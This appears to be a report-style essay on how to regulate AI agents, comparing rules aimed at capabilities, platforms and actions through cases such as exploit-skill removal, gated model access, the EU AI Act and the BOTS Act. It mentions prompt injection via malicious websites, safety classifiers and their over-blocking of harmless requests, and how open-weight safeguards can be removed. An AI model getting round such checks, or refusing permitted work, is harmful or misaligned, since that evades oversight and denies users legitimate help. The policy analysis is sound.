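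An organisation first lists its agent's capabilities and looks up the risks of each. One risk of internet access, for example, is that a malicious website plants instructions. The organisation then scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and sets aside those that score below its chosen thresholds. For each remaining risk it adopts controls, such as a filter that detects planted instructions. Some controls are compulsory, some are standard but adaptable, and others are only for high-risk systems.

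Khoo and colleagues apply the framework to two invented agents. A research assistant with three capabilities has 38 possible risks, of which ten pass the thresholds and call for 17 controls. An agent that builds web apps has seven capabilities and 48 possible risks, of which 25 pass. More risks pass for the second agent partly because its imaginary company is more cautious and sets a lower threshold. Two organisations could therefore apply different controls to the same agent. Khoo and colleagues had not yet tested whether the framework reduces harm in practice.

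The framework doesn't fit substitution well. Khoo and colleagues consider three kinds of failure: the agent performs badly, an attacker manipulates it, or one of its tools breaks. None of these has happened when an agent gets full marks on a student's quiz. Their draft list includes only two risks for computer use: planted instructions and the exposure of sensitive data. A university could use the framework to govern its own agents, but not to keep students' agents out of Canvas.

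### Whether the premises support the conclusion

Several tools can produce the same result, although they may differ in price, speed and reliability. A rule about one tool leaves people free to use the others. How much this matters depends on how many people would switch tools, and in 2026 most of the public would not.

But these two premises only show what is wrong with rules about tools, not that rules about capabilities are the best replacement. A rule about an act, such as submitting a quiz, would also cover every tool, whether the student used Lens, Comet or a cheating service. A rule could instead apply to a place, such as eBay's website, or to a system's intended purpose, as in EU law.

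Whether a capability stays the same from tool to tool depends on how "capability" is defined. ChatGPT in the Atlas browser could not fill a shopping cart until the user turned on agent mode. The model may already have had that capability, but the system as a whole gained it only with agent mode. Khoo and colleagues apply the term to the whole system, defining capabilities as what an agent can do with the tools and resources it has.

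Their list also mixes results with means. "Business transactions" is a result, which an agent can reach by clicking through a shop's website or by using the shop's API. "Computer use" is a means, and they list API use separately. A ban on computer use would therefore still let an agent make the same purchase through an API, which is the problem that capability rules are supposed to solve. Defining every capability by its result would close this gap, but a rule against "buying things" is already close to a rule about a particular action.

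### One agent, a tax form and a quiz

The most serious objection to rules that target capabilities is that an agent uses the same abilities for nearly everything. Suppose a student has a browser agent that can file a tax form and take a biology quiz. For both tasks, the agent opens a page where the student is signed in, reads each box label or question, finds the answer in a document or works it out, enters it, and presses "Submit" at the end.

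A rule-maker who wanted to stop the quiz could try removing several capabilities:

| Capability removed | Effect on the quiz | Effect on the tax form |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking and typing | The agent can only suggest answers | The student has to fill in every box |
| Working in signed-in accounts | The agent cannot open the quiz | The agent cannot open the form |
| Pressing "Submit" | The student presses it instead | The student checks the form and presses it |
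| Answering from the model's own knowledge | The agent needs the course notes | The agent can copy figures but not explain the rules |

Preventing an agent from pressing "Submit" makes it safer for filling in a tax form, because the student has to submit the form and might catch a mistake first. It doesn't prevent cheating on coursework, since the student can press the button themselves. Preventing the agent from using the model's own knowledge comes closest to separating the two tasks. However, that would make the agent useless for planning a trip or comparing kettles, and a student could still cheat by giving it the course notes.

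Dividing skills more finely would not solve this. An accounting teacher might set a practice tax return as a quiz, and the agent would fill in the same boxes as on a real return. The two tasks differ in what the recipient wants. A tax office wants correct figures and will usually accept them from an accountant, while a teacher wants to find out what the student knows.

Mills's idea of instructing agents not to do coursework might work quite well on Canvas, but it would restrict only one use of form-filling, and agents would still be able to fill in forms. The agent's provider would also have to decide whether the agent should help a teacher try out a new quiz or enter answers dictated by a student with a disability.

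In computer security, "capability" can also mean a permission, such as access to a particular folder. Chen and colleagues compare an agent to a partly trusted human delegate and want to limit the authority it receives. Such limits would help a taxpayer who wants to keep the agent out of their bank account, but not the teacher, because the student would gladly give it access to Canvas.

### When removing a capability is worth it

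A simple calculation shows why capability limits suit some skills better than others. Suppose that a share h of the uses of a capability is harmful, that each harmful use does harm H, and that each legitimate use is worth V. If nobody switches to another tool, removing the capability does more good than harm only when

hH > (1 − h)V, or H/V > (1 − h)/h.

If one in 100 forms that agents fill in is a forbidden quiz, then h = 0.01 and the right-hand side is 99. To justify a ban on form filling, a forbidden quiz would have to do more than 99 times as much harm as an ordinary form does good, which is hard to believe. Now suppose people use a model to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws, and one in 100 of these uses leads to a real attack. An attack that shuts down a hospital could easily do more than 99 times as much harm as a typical security test does good.

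Restricting a capability is also more practical when few people need it. A company can check applications from security researchers who want to write exploits, but it could not check everyone who wants help with a form.

Dangerous skills also have legitimate uses, so rules that target capabilities still face the dual-use objection. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A model that refused to discuss such toxins could not have helped them.

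### Removing a skill during training

Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, tried to remove a dangerous skill from the model itself. As Moonshot scaled up training, Kimi K3.1 Pro became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. For the version it released in October 2026, Moonshot removed the security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

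Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. A version trained with the security data solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 per cent. The older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 per cent, Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Removing the data therefore reduced the gain over Kimi K3 from 57.2 points to 47.7, or by only about a sixth.

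This limit applies whether someone uses K3.1 Pro in Moonshot's app, in another company's agent or on their own computer, because the model was never trained on the removed material. But the small effect of removing it suggests that hacking is hard to separate from programming. Much of what a model needs to write an exploit, such as tracing how a program handles memory, also helps it fix ordinary bugs. Moonshot's filter may also have missed some security material.

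Moonshot aimed only to keep its open release from pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. By its count, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7 per cent on the same test. K3.1 Pro would have scored 4.8 points higher than that without the cuts, but scored lower with them. The cuts met Moonshot's aim but made little difference to what an attacker can download, since DeepSeek's higher-scoring model is also open.

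### One model with two levels of access

Anthropic leaves the dangerous skills in its model and controls who can use them. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the latest versions are again one model with two sets of safeguards, and organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos, the more permissive version. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that OpenAI has a similar arrangement for its models with strong hacking skills.

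According to Anthropic, the cybersecurity safeguards in the previous version, Fable 5.1, used a detector that examined the model's internal activity during every conversation and flagged anything related to hacking. A second AI model then helped decide whether to block the conversation. On most interfaces, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the blocked requests instead.

These safeguards had a much larger effect than Moonshot's cuts. Mythos 5.1, tested without them, wrote a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts on known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Some of the browser's usual defences were absent in that test. By contrast, Fable 5.1 performed almost the same as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks, and Anthropic concluded that releasing Fable 5.1 gave the public no extra help with them.

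Anthropic runs the model on servers it controls, so it can check requests the same way whether they come from a chat window, a browser agent or another company's product, which is close to complete mediation. A user who switches between Fable products still meets the same check, but a student who switches from Lens to Comet meets none.

The checks also block legitimate work. When Anthropic introduced the two levels in June 2026, the safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests, though they took effect in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) compares the two versions on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of technical tasks in subjects such as physics simulation and computer-aided design. None of the tasks involves hacking, but Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8. Anthropic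 attributes the gap to an earlier, less precise version of its cybersecurity safeguards.

Anthropic at first blocked almost every biology question put to Fable 5. An update in August cut the number of blocked requests by about 85 per cent, mostly by letting through everyday questions about health and schoolwork. Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, so professional biologists could not rely on it.

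Even here, Anthropic has had to allow some uses of a skill and block others. Fable 5.1 will look for security flaws in source code for anyone, but not in compiled programs, because attackers more often have to work with those. The rule also blocks people with good reasons to examine compiled programs. It is workable because compiled programs look different from source code, while the tax form and the quiz offer no such visible difference.

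A narrow product can also be a safe way to offer a dangerous capability. Claude Security, which Anthropic sells to business customers, uses Mythos 5.1 to scan their code for flaws and suggest repairs for a person to review. Customers benefit from the model's hacking skills without getting a general-purpose agent that would also write attacks.

### What open weights change

Anthropic's approach depends on keeping the weights private. If it published them, anyone could run the model without the detector and would in effect have Mythos. Forkast points out that people can quickly remove the safeguards from an open model such as Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published in July, and run copies on computers with no network connection. K3's safeguards were already weak. American and British government evaluators found that they did not stop the model from attempting to write exploits or carry out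 attacks, according to NIST, the US standards agency.

The gaps that Moonshot left in K3.1 Pro's training are harder to fill than a filter is to remove, but someone with the weights can train the model further. Companies have added a lot of hacking skill this way. K3.1 Pro is itself K3 with more training, as Kimi's announcement explains. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Z.ai, another Chinese company, improved GLM-5.3's coding and agent skills solely by training its predecessor further. Most attackers have far less computing power than these companies, but they would need to recover only 9.5 points.

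The decision to publish a model's weights is therefore a developer's last good chance to impose a limit. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights to test the model's hacking skills. Anthropic can correct a mistake in Fable's safeguards later, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The UK AI Security Institute calls the result "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

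An attacker whom Fable turns away can also download an open model from another company, such as K3.1 Pro. The open model may be worse at the job, but the institute estimates that open models are only four to seven months behind the best closed ones. A limit on closed models therefore gives defenders some months to find and repair flaws. Moonshot argues that defenders need open models too, for example to check old code that rarely gets a security review.

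Rules that delay the spread of exploit capabilities by a few months can be valuable, but rules can no longer delay the spread of clicking and typing, because anyone can already download AutoGLM-Phone or GUI-Owl, the open-weight agents that operated real phone apps in Sun and colleagues' tests.

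## Rules that target surfaces

A browser agent uses the same clicks to fill in a tax form and a biology quiz, but the tax office and the university each control their own page. The university can forbid agents in graded quizzes while the tax office allows them on its forms, and neither has to decide what agents should be able to do elsewhere.

### Why the place matters

Many acts are harmful only in some contexts. Having an agent answer ten questions about cell division is cheating in a graded quiz but fine when a teacher is checking a new quiz for mistakes. The university can tell these cases apart because it set the quiz and knows who is enrolled, who teaches the course and which students may use assistive software. The agent's provider sees only a page of questions and the user's request for answers.

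A limit on one page also causes little disruption, because the university changes only its own rules and other websites carry on as before. It is more precise than a limit on the agent's capabilities, too. In the calculation for capability limits, a ban on all form filling was worthwhile only if a forbidden quiz did more than 99 times as much harm as an ordinary form did good. Suppose instead that nine in ten uses of an agent on graded quiz pages are forbidden, and the rest are students with disabilities dictating their answers. The threshold then falls from 99 to about 0.11, so a ban on those pages could be worthwhile even if each forbidden quiz did fairly little harm.

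Rules that target surfaces are less useful when an act is harmful everywhere. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the European Union's main AI law, lists nine prohibited practices. The newest prohibition, in effect since December 2026, covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Nothing an app's owner knows about the context could make such images acceptable, so there is no reason to let each owner decide.

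### The door made for people

A surface rule works only on the surfaces where its owner enforces it. Meituan can close its API to outside programs, but a phone agent can still press the buttons in Meituan's app. To enforce a rule against agents there, Meituan would first have to recognise them.

An owner can avoid this difficulty by applying the same rule to every visitor, as the Wall Street Journal does with its subscription check. A ticket seller that allows two seats per account limits fans equally whether or not they use an agent, though a broker with 50 accounts can still buy 100 seats. Such rules also burden people who have done nothing wrong, such as a working parent who must travel to campus for a supervised exam. And they don't help an owner who wants to let people do something but stop software from doing it, as many teachers do.

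Part of the task may also take place outside the surface that a rule covers. A student can photograph a quiz question, show the picture to a chatbot on a phone, and type the answer into Canvas. Rules about agents in Canvas would not apply, because no agent opened the page. Publishers have the same problem when an agent reconstructs an article from copies and reports on other websites.

Relying on owners also means relying on thousands of separate decisions. A bank can employ people to write and enforce a policy on agents, but the owner of a small shop may never have thought about agents. Surface rules are therefore most dependable when the owner alone controls something valuable and already checks everyone who asks for it, as a bank does before a transfer.

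### When the owner sells a rival product

The owner of a surface knows the context, but it may also want to keep out a competitor. According to Jones Day, Perplexity argued in the lawsuit over Comet that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing AI product that undermined its advertising and upselling. An agent told to buy one plain kettle is harder to persuade to buy more, or to buy a more expensive one. Many of the Chinese companies that refused the Doubao phone assistant also have their own AI products or shopping services.

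A bank may sincerely fear fraud and also dislike software that moves savings to whichever bank pays the most interest. Outsiders can rarely prove which reason mattered more, so it is more useful to examine the rule itself. If a shop lets its own assistant store a card and order after one confirmation, it can hardly call the same behaviour reckless in a rival's assistant. A ban can also be much wider than the danger the shop describes. For example, the risk of mistaken orders is a good reason to require confirmation at the checkout, but it does little to justify stopping an agent from reading prices.

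But requiring owners to treat every agent alike would go too far. A shop can inspect its own assistant, correct it the same day and refund customers for its errors. It can't do any of this with Perplexity's agent, so it may reasonably ask Perplexity to identify the agent, protect customers' passwords and pay for faulty orders. If the shop publishes these conditions instead of refusing without explanation, a rival can try to meet them and a court can judge whether they are fair.

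A law forcing owners to admit agents that meet the owners' conditions is more justified when customers can't easily go elsewhere. If a small kettle shop bans all agents, its customers can buy from another shop. People in China can't replace WeChat so easily, because their friends use it. A duty to admit outside agents therefore makes most sense for a few very large platforms. Even for those, a regulator would have to decide which of the owner's security conditions were really about security, and agents may change faster than it can decide.

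### Whether the user's permission is enough

American courts have not settled whether an agent needs the platform's permission as well as the user's. The Power Ventures ruling favours the platform. The Ninth Circuit first paused the injunction against Comet, then ended it in August 2026, but did not decide whether a customer can authorise an agent that the shop has banned.

The argument for letting the user decide is that the agent does only what the user could do by hand. If using an agent required the website owner's consent, the owner could presumably also forbid a screen reader or an ad-blocking browser. Requiring permission in advance would also keep agents off most small websites, since their owners may never get round to giving it.

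The argument for the platform is that the shop owns the computers and the customer can't change the account agreement alone. The shop also opened its pages expecting visitors to behave like people. A customer might look at 30 kettles in an evening, while an agent could check every product's price each hour. The shop could solve this particular problem by applying the same request limit to everyone, but until then it would have to pay for the extra traffic.

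Asking whose interests are at stake can resolve much of this disagreement. Users can accept risks to their own money and privacy, but not on behalf of the friends whose WeChat messages their phone uploads, the fans who lose tickets to faster software, or the classmates who did the quiz themselves. These people have no say in the user's instructions, and often only the platform can protect them, so its refusal should count for a lot. When an agent orders a kettle for its user, the platform is mostly protecting its own interests. Its costs may justify a fee or a limit on traffic, but they are a weaker reason to block the agent.

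The same distinction helps when a platform has said nothing. An agent could reasonably treat silence as permission to compare prices, but not to read a group chat. ByteDance's second phone assistant was to take a similar approach, phasing in the apps of silent companies according to risk.

### The EU AI Act and intended purpose

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, also regulates by context, but it mostly relies on a product's maker to say what the product is for. According to *AI Act* (2025), a guide by the European Parliament's research service, the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The rules for systems resemble surface rules because they apply to a product sold for a particular use. Recruitment software that ranks applicants counts as high-risk, while an app that ranks holiday photos does not, even if both use the same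 model.

The EU AI Act allows high-risk systems, but their providers must make sure that the systems work accurately, that people can oversee them, and that the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights have been assessed. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product or because its intended purpose is listed in Annex III. The Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation.

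The European Commission, the EU's executive, explains how it interprets this definition in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Annex III list covers uses in eight areas, including education, employment, credit and policing, and is exhaustive unless the Commission formally amends it. It does not include buying a kettle for a customer or taking a quiz for a student. In education, it covers systems for deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, and monitoring students for prohibited behaviour. A system that a university uses to watch for cheating could therefore be high-risk even though the agent that does the cheating is not. This is because the list mainly protects people whom AI systems judge or watch, rather than institutions that people use AI to deceive.

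The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that the Act's existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models cover them, but calls the Commission's thinking about agents preliminary. It adds that a model's autonomy and use of tools can help decide whether the model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for its provider. Those duties depend on the model's capabilities, so they apply whichever product the model runs in.

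### Paragraph 12 and products that do everything

Intended purpose is easy to identify for a narrow product but not for an agent that its provider sells for almost any task. Bertuzzi (2025), in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, wrote that the concept "sits oddly" with general-purpose systems. By then, some providers were trying to reduce their obligations by excluding high-risk uses in their usage policies.

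The Commission addresses this in paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines by considering everything the provider has written about the system, including contracts, terms of service, usage policies and advertisements. If these materials present the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat it as intended for those uses, and therefore as high-risk. This applies particularly when the system can handle such uses and people can be expected to use it that way.

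Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote it. Suppose a company advertises an agent that "handles all your office work", shows it picking the best of 50 CVs, and excludes recruitment only in its terms. The agent would be high-risk under paragraph 12. To avoid this, the company would have to drop the demonstration and state the exclusion clearly and concretely in all its materials.

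One objection is that this stretches the word "intended". The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose, yet under paragraph 12 a foreseeable use can count as intended because the provider failed to exclude it. But if providers could avoid the rules by staying silent, they would have every reason to describe their agents vaguely. A company that advertises an agent for all office work also profits when employers use it for hiring. The draft does not treat ability alone as intention. For example, a system for evaluating companies' bids does not become high-risk just because it could in theory evaluate a bid from a self-employed person.

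A more serious weakness is that paragraph 12 covers what the provider writes and does not require the agent to refuse the excluded task. A provider could exclude recruitment in every document and still sell an agent that ranks applicants whenever someone asks. The exclusion would change who is legally responsible without making the ranking harder to get.

Providers may also want to allow a high-risk use for only some customers. The MLex article raised the question of what would happen if OpenAI banned CV screening in ChatGPT except for a few high-value clients. Paragraph 12 counts contracts among the relevant materials, so such a deal would weaken OpenAI's claim to have excluded the use. But the paragraph doesn't specify whether all of ChatGPT would become high-risk or only the service those clients use. OpenAI could make this clearer by selling those clients a separate product with its own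 instructions, since the rule fits narrow products best.

### Sorting job applications with a general agent

Suppose an employer receives 300 applications for an accounting job and gives a general-purpose agent access to the inbox. The agent compares each CV with the job description, scores the applicant out of 100, and lists the best ten for a manager to interview.

The uses listed in Annex III include analysing and filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. The European Commission's draft gives a very similar example, a tool that produces a "top 5" for recruiters, and classifies it as high-risk even though the recruiters can overrule it. The classification stays the same if the manager carefully reads all ten CVs, or even all 300, because human review does not change the system's purpose. The Act requires high-risk systems to have human oversight, and having it does not exempt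 them from the classification.

The Act exempts a listed system if it only does a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, looks for patterns in past decisions, or prepares for an assessment. Scoring applicants is none of these. It probably also counts as profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics, such as likely performance at work, and a listed system that does profiling is never exempt. The law firm Osborne Clarke warns in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the exemption may be narrower than many providers expect.

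The same agent could do other jobs in the same hiring process with quite different results:

| What the agent does | Status under the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Suggests changes to a candidate's CV, at the candidate's request | Not a listed use |
| Ranks vacancies for a candidate who runs the search | Not a listed use |
| Files information from CVs in a database that recruiters can search | Listed but exempt |
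| Checks a qualification against an official register | Listed but exempt |
| Arranges interview times | Listed but exempt |
| Suggests vacancies to jobseekers on behalf of an employment agency | High-risk |
| Scores applicants or lists the best ones for the employer | High-risk |

An AI agent uses the same skill to compare a CV with a job description whether a candidate or an employer asks. A bad answer gives the candidate a weaker CV, unless they ignore the advice. When the employer is the one asking, a bad answer can get the candidate rejected, perhaps because the agent gives lower scores to people with disabilities. A rule against the skill itself would restrain employers, but it would also take useful help away from candidates.

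### Several agents, one purpose

An employer might try to stay within the exemptions by dividing the work among several agents. One could copy qualifications into a spreadsheet, another could score the rows, and a third could email the applicants. The Commission's draft treats them as a single system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, and it specifically mentions linked agents. The copying agent would then lose the exemption it would have had alone, because the scoring agent uses its output.

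A part can keep its exemption if it is separable and does not influence the decision. An agent that arranges interviews after a manager has chosen the candidates would probably qualify. But the scheduling would be harder to separate from the hiring decision if the agent offered the earliest times to applicants with the highest scores and the employer hired the first suitable person it met.

A model that sees only one small step of a task is less likely to notice a problem and refuse. Assessing linked agents separately has the same weakness. A regulator who assesses them together can see all the steps and recognise what they are for. But the agents may come from three companies that never intended their products for recruitment, so the person who combined them may be the only one who intended the result.

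### When an employer becomes a provider

The Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system a deployer, and gives it fewer duties than the provider. Under Article 25, a deployer or another third party takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of another system in a way that makes that system high-risk. The last condition expressly covers general-purpose systems.

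Suppose the agent's provider has clearly excluded recruitment in all its materials, so the agent it sold is not high-risk. An employer that sets the agent up to score every job application has given it a new purpose, and may become the provider of a high-risk recruitment system. The employer would then have to meet requirements designed for software companies, probably without access to the model or its training data.

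It is less clear whether a single request makes the user an AI provider. A café owner who once asks an agent to pick the best three of 20 applicants has also used it for a purpose its provider excluded. Calling the owner an AI provider seems excessive, but ignoring all informal use would let a large employer avoid the rules by having managers type the request each time. A sensible rule would cover regular or organised use, whether or not the employer has saved any instructions. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, and the law firm Freshfields expects that deciding when an employer's changes make it a provider will often require case-by-case analysis.

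Article 25 would be hard to enforce against such an employer. Authorities can read a provider's advertisements and penalise a provider that misclassifies a system to avoid the rules, but a manager's request to an agent is not public, and a rejected applicant usually sees only an email. A company that finds regulated recruitment software too expensive could therefore switch to a general-purpose agent with little risk of discovery, although it would take on more legal responsibility.

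### When the rules take effect

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. Those for the Annex III list, which includes recruitment, were due on 2 August 2026 but now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. In June 2026, the EU's Council gave final approval to the package of amendments that postponed them, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported. The EU delayed the rules partly because the technical standards companies need were not ready. According to the European Parliament, only one standard, on quality management, had come out by October 2026.

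The guidelines are still a draft too. The Commission published them on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, but it does not appear to have done so by early December. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), dated 24 November, lists a new draft template for assessing effects on fundamental rights among the Commission's latest steps, but no final guidelines on classification. It also reports that members of the Act's Advisory Forum discussed agents that month as a possible subject for future work.

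Even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But national authorities will probably still consult paragraph 12 when they decide which providers to investigate. Providers of general-purpose agents have until December 2027 to choose between meeting the requirements for high-risk systems and consistently excluding high-risk uses.

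## Rules that target actions

The EU's rules on intended purpose depend on what a product is for, so they are awkward to apply to a café owner who once asks an agent to pick three of 20 job applicants. A rule about rejecting applicants would cover the owner whether they used recruitment software, a general-purpose agent or no software at all.

### Why a rule might follow the act

The argument for such rules is short:

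1. Harm comes from acts. An agent that could empty a bank account hurts nobody until it makes a transfer.
2. The same act does the same harm whichever tool performs it.
3. So the rule should apply to the act and not to the tool.

Rules that target actions apply whichever AI product someone uses. A customer who switches from a restricted shopping assistant to a browser agent still has to place an order, so a check on every order covers both products. These rules can also distinguish the tax form from the biology quiz, because filing a return and handing in someone else's answers are different acts.

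The first premise is weakest where one act can be catastrophic. If an attack on a hospital is likely to succeed before anyone can stop it, enforcing a rule against such attacks would come too late, so it makes sense to limit the ability to write exploits as well.

The second premise requires care in deciding what counts as the same act. An agent can place a thousand orders in the time a person places one, but a rule can limit the number of orders. Quizzes are harder to write rules for because the teacher objects to who did the work. The rule must forbid submitting answers that someone or something else produced, and only the university can say which quizzes it covers. Many action rules therefore depend on facts that only the owner of a surface knows.

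### The BOTS Act

The United States has had a rule much like this for concert tickets since 2016. The Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act makes it illegal to get around a security measure that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted purchase limits or its rules on the order of buying. The act applies to events at venues with more than 200 seats, according to National Law Review's *The FTC BOTS Act* (2025). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, enforces the act and says it bans using fake identities to beat a purchase limit and reselling tickets that the reseller knew or should have known were bought that way.

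Despite its name, the Act does not mention bots. When the FTC sued ticket brokers including Key Investment Group in August 2025, the brokers argued that the Act did not apply to them because they did not use bots. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland rejected this argument in April 2026 (*Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC*), because the Act forbids "any person" to circumvent the measures. Judge George Russell reasoned that bots, the people who program them, or a group of people working together could all cause the same harm, which is very close to the second premise.

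The FTC alleges that the brokers used more than 13,000 Ticketmaster accounts, many under invented names, to buy over 107,000 tickets in 14 months. For one Taylor Swift concert with a limit of six tickets, they allegedly bought 273 tickets through 49 accounts. That averages fewer than six per account, so each purchase could have looked legitimate on its own. For a Bruce Springsteen concert with a limit of four, they allegedly bought 1,530 tickets through 277 accounts, an average of more than five, which a check of individual accounts should have detected. The brokers say Ticketmaster encouraged what they did. Judge Russell was deciding only whether the case could go ahead, so he left that dispute for later, but he wrote that the Act applies no matter how vigorously a seller enforces its own policies.

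The BOTS Act protects only limits that a seller has posted and backed with some kind of control, so it is not a pure action rule. A fan whose agent buys two seats within the limit without bypassing any control has probably not broken the law, but might have if the agent defeated a check meant to keep the queue fair.

Enforcement has been rare. The Act lay "somewhat dormant" until January 2021, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *FTC Brings First BOTS Act Case Against Online Ticket Brokers*. Robertson's *FTC fines three ticket scalping companies for illegally using bots* reports that the three companies in the first case had bought more than 150,000 tickets and would pay a total of $3.7 million. A broker might regard that amount, less than $25 a ticket, as a cost of doing business. According to the National Consumers League, a consumer group, the Key Investment Group suit was only the second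 time in nearly a decade that the FTC had used the Act.

Enforcement has since picked up. President Trump ordered the FTC in March 2025 to enforce the Act rigorously, and that September the agency and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its owner, Live Nation, partly under the Act, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sues Live Nation and Ticketmaster for Deceptive Pricing Tactics*. The FTC (2026) told the Senate that it would keep putting resources into BOTS Act cases. Still, the first nine years suggest that a well-targeted rule does little unless someone pays for the work of finding out who is behind 13,000 accounts.

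### China's three kinds of decision

China has begun to apply the same idea to agents in general. On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and two other government bodies issued the *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents*. The administration's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) explains why the document was needed. It lists phone assistants first among the new products and includes unauthorised actions and loss of control among the risks.

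Point 6 of the Opinions, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates in full, separates decisions that only the user may make from those an agent may make with the user's authorisation and those it may make alone. Users keep the right to know what the agent does and the final say over it, even when it decides alone. An agent must not go beyond what its user authorised. Point 7 calls for guardrails on agents' behaviour and, in important settings, records for tracing what an agent did.

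The Opinions do not assign particular acts to the three groups. An agent might, for example, compare kettles alone, order one with authorisation, and leave taking out a loan to the user. Geopolitechs lists placing orders, making payments, deleting files and emailing customers as questions that regulators may now have to settle. The answers will probably differ by industry, because point 11 provides for filing, testing and product recalls in sensitive sectors, and mostly self-assessment and platform rules for office work and entertainment. Point 6 also divides authority only between a user and an agent, so it would not settle whether Taobao must let the Doubao phone place an order that the phone's owner has authorised.

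Legal commentators describe the force of the Opinions differently. Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*, presents them as one of three regulatory developments China introduced in July 2026. Meng, in *Innovation & Regulation as Inseparable Objectives*, writes that they give companies clear boundaries and a basis for enforcement. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls them a policy document. It says that China still has no dedicated rules for agents and that their makers must follow existing laws on data, algorithms and generated content.

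Legal 500's account fits the official record best. Xinhua, the state news agency, calls the Opinions guidelines in *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The regulator describes them as a way to carry out an earlier policy that aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of new smart devices and agents by 2027, so they are partly meant to spread the use of agents. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* quotes the lawyer Wang Xinrui, who also considers them a supporting document and expects legislation to follow.

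The July date probably comes from a different set of rules, China's binding measures on companion chatbots, which took effect on 15 July according to *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanised Interactive Services*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of regulations. The database's *Cyberspace Administration issued implementation opinions on standardised application and innovative development* gives 8 May as the date of adoption and no date of entry into force. A user whose agent ordered an unwanted kettle would therefore have to rely on existing law, though the three groups show what future rules may contain.

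Payments are the first area where China has gone into more detail. On 24 August 2026, a state-backed payment association issued the country's first industry guidelines for payments by agents, which include a "know your agent" mechanism, according to Caixin's *China Pioneers ‘Know Your Agent’ Rules for AI Payments* (2026). The name adapts "know your customer", banks' duty to check who their clients are. The association acted under the central bank's guidance to reduce unauthorised transactions as agents begin to book flights and order food. These guidelines are not law either. Within days, the central bank was urging the financial sector to agree on unified rules and standards, partly to keep the market from fragmenting, according to Caixin's *AI Agent Payment Risks Catch PBOC’s Eye* (2026).

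Rules that target actions are unusually well suited to payments. An agent can shop on any website through any browser, but its order usually has to pass through a bank or payment company before it ships. A few such companies can check the purchase even when the shop doesn't know that an agent is involved.

### Checking an act before it happens

To prevent a forbidden act, software has to check it before it takes effect. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, describe how an organisation could do this for the agents it runs. Their paper is a design, without experiments. In outline, it works like this:

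1. The agent proposes an act, such as sending an email, but cannot yet carry it out.
2. A separate program, the policy engine, holds the act and runs the organisation's policies on it. A policy can take into account which agent is asking, what it has done so far in the task, what it now proposes, and what the organisation's other agents have done.
3. Each policy returns a number from 0 to 1, the probability that the act would break it. Most policies return only 0 or 1.
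4. The engine combines the numbers into one score. It then lets the act go ahead, asks a person, or ends the task.

If the policies return q₁, q₂ and so on up to qₙ, the combined score is

v = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ).

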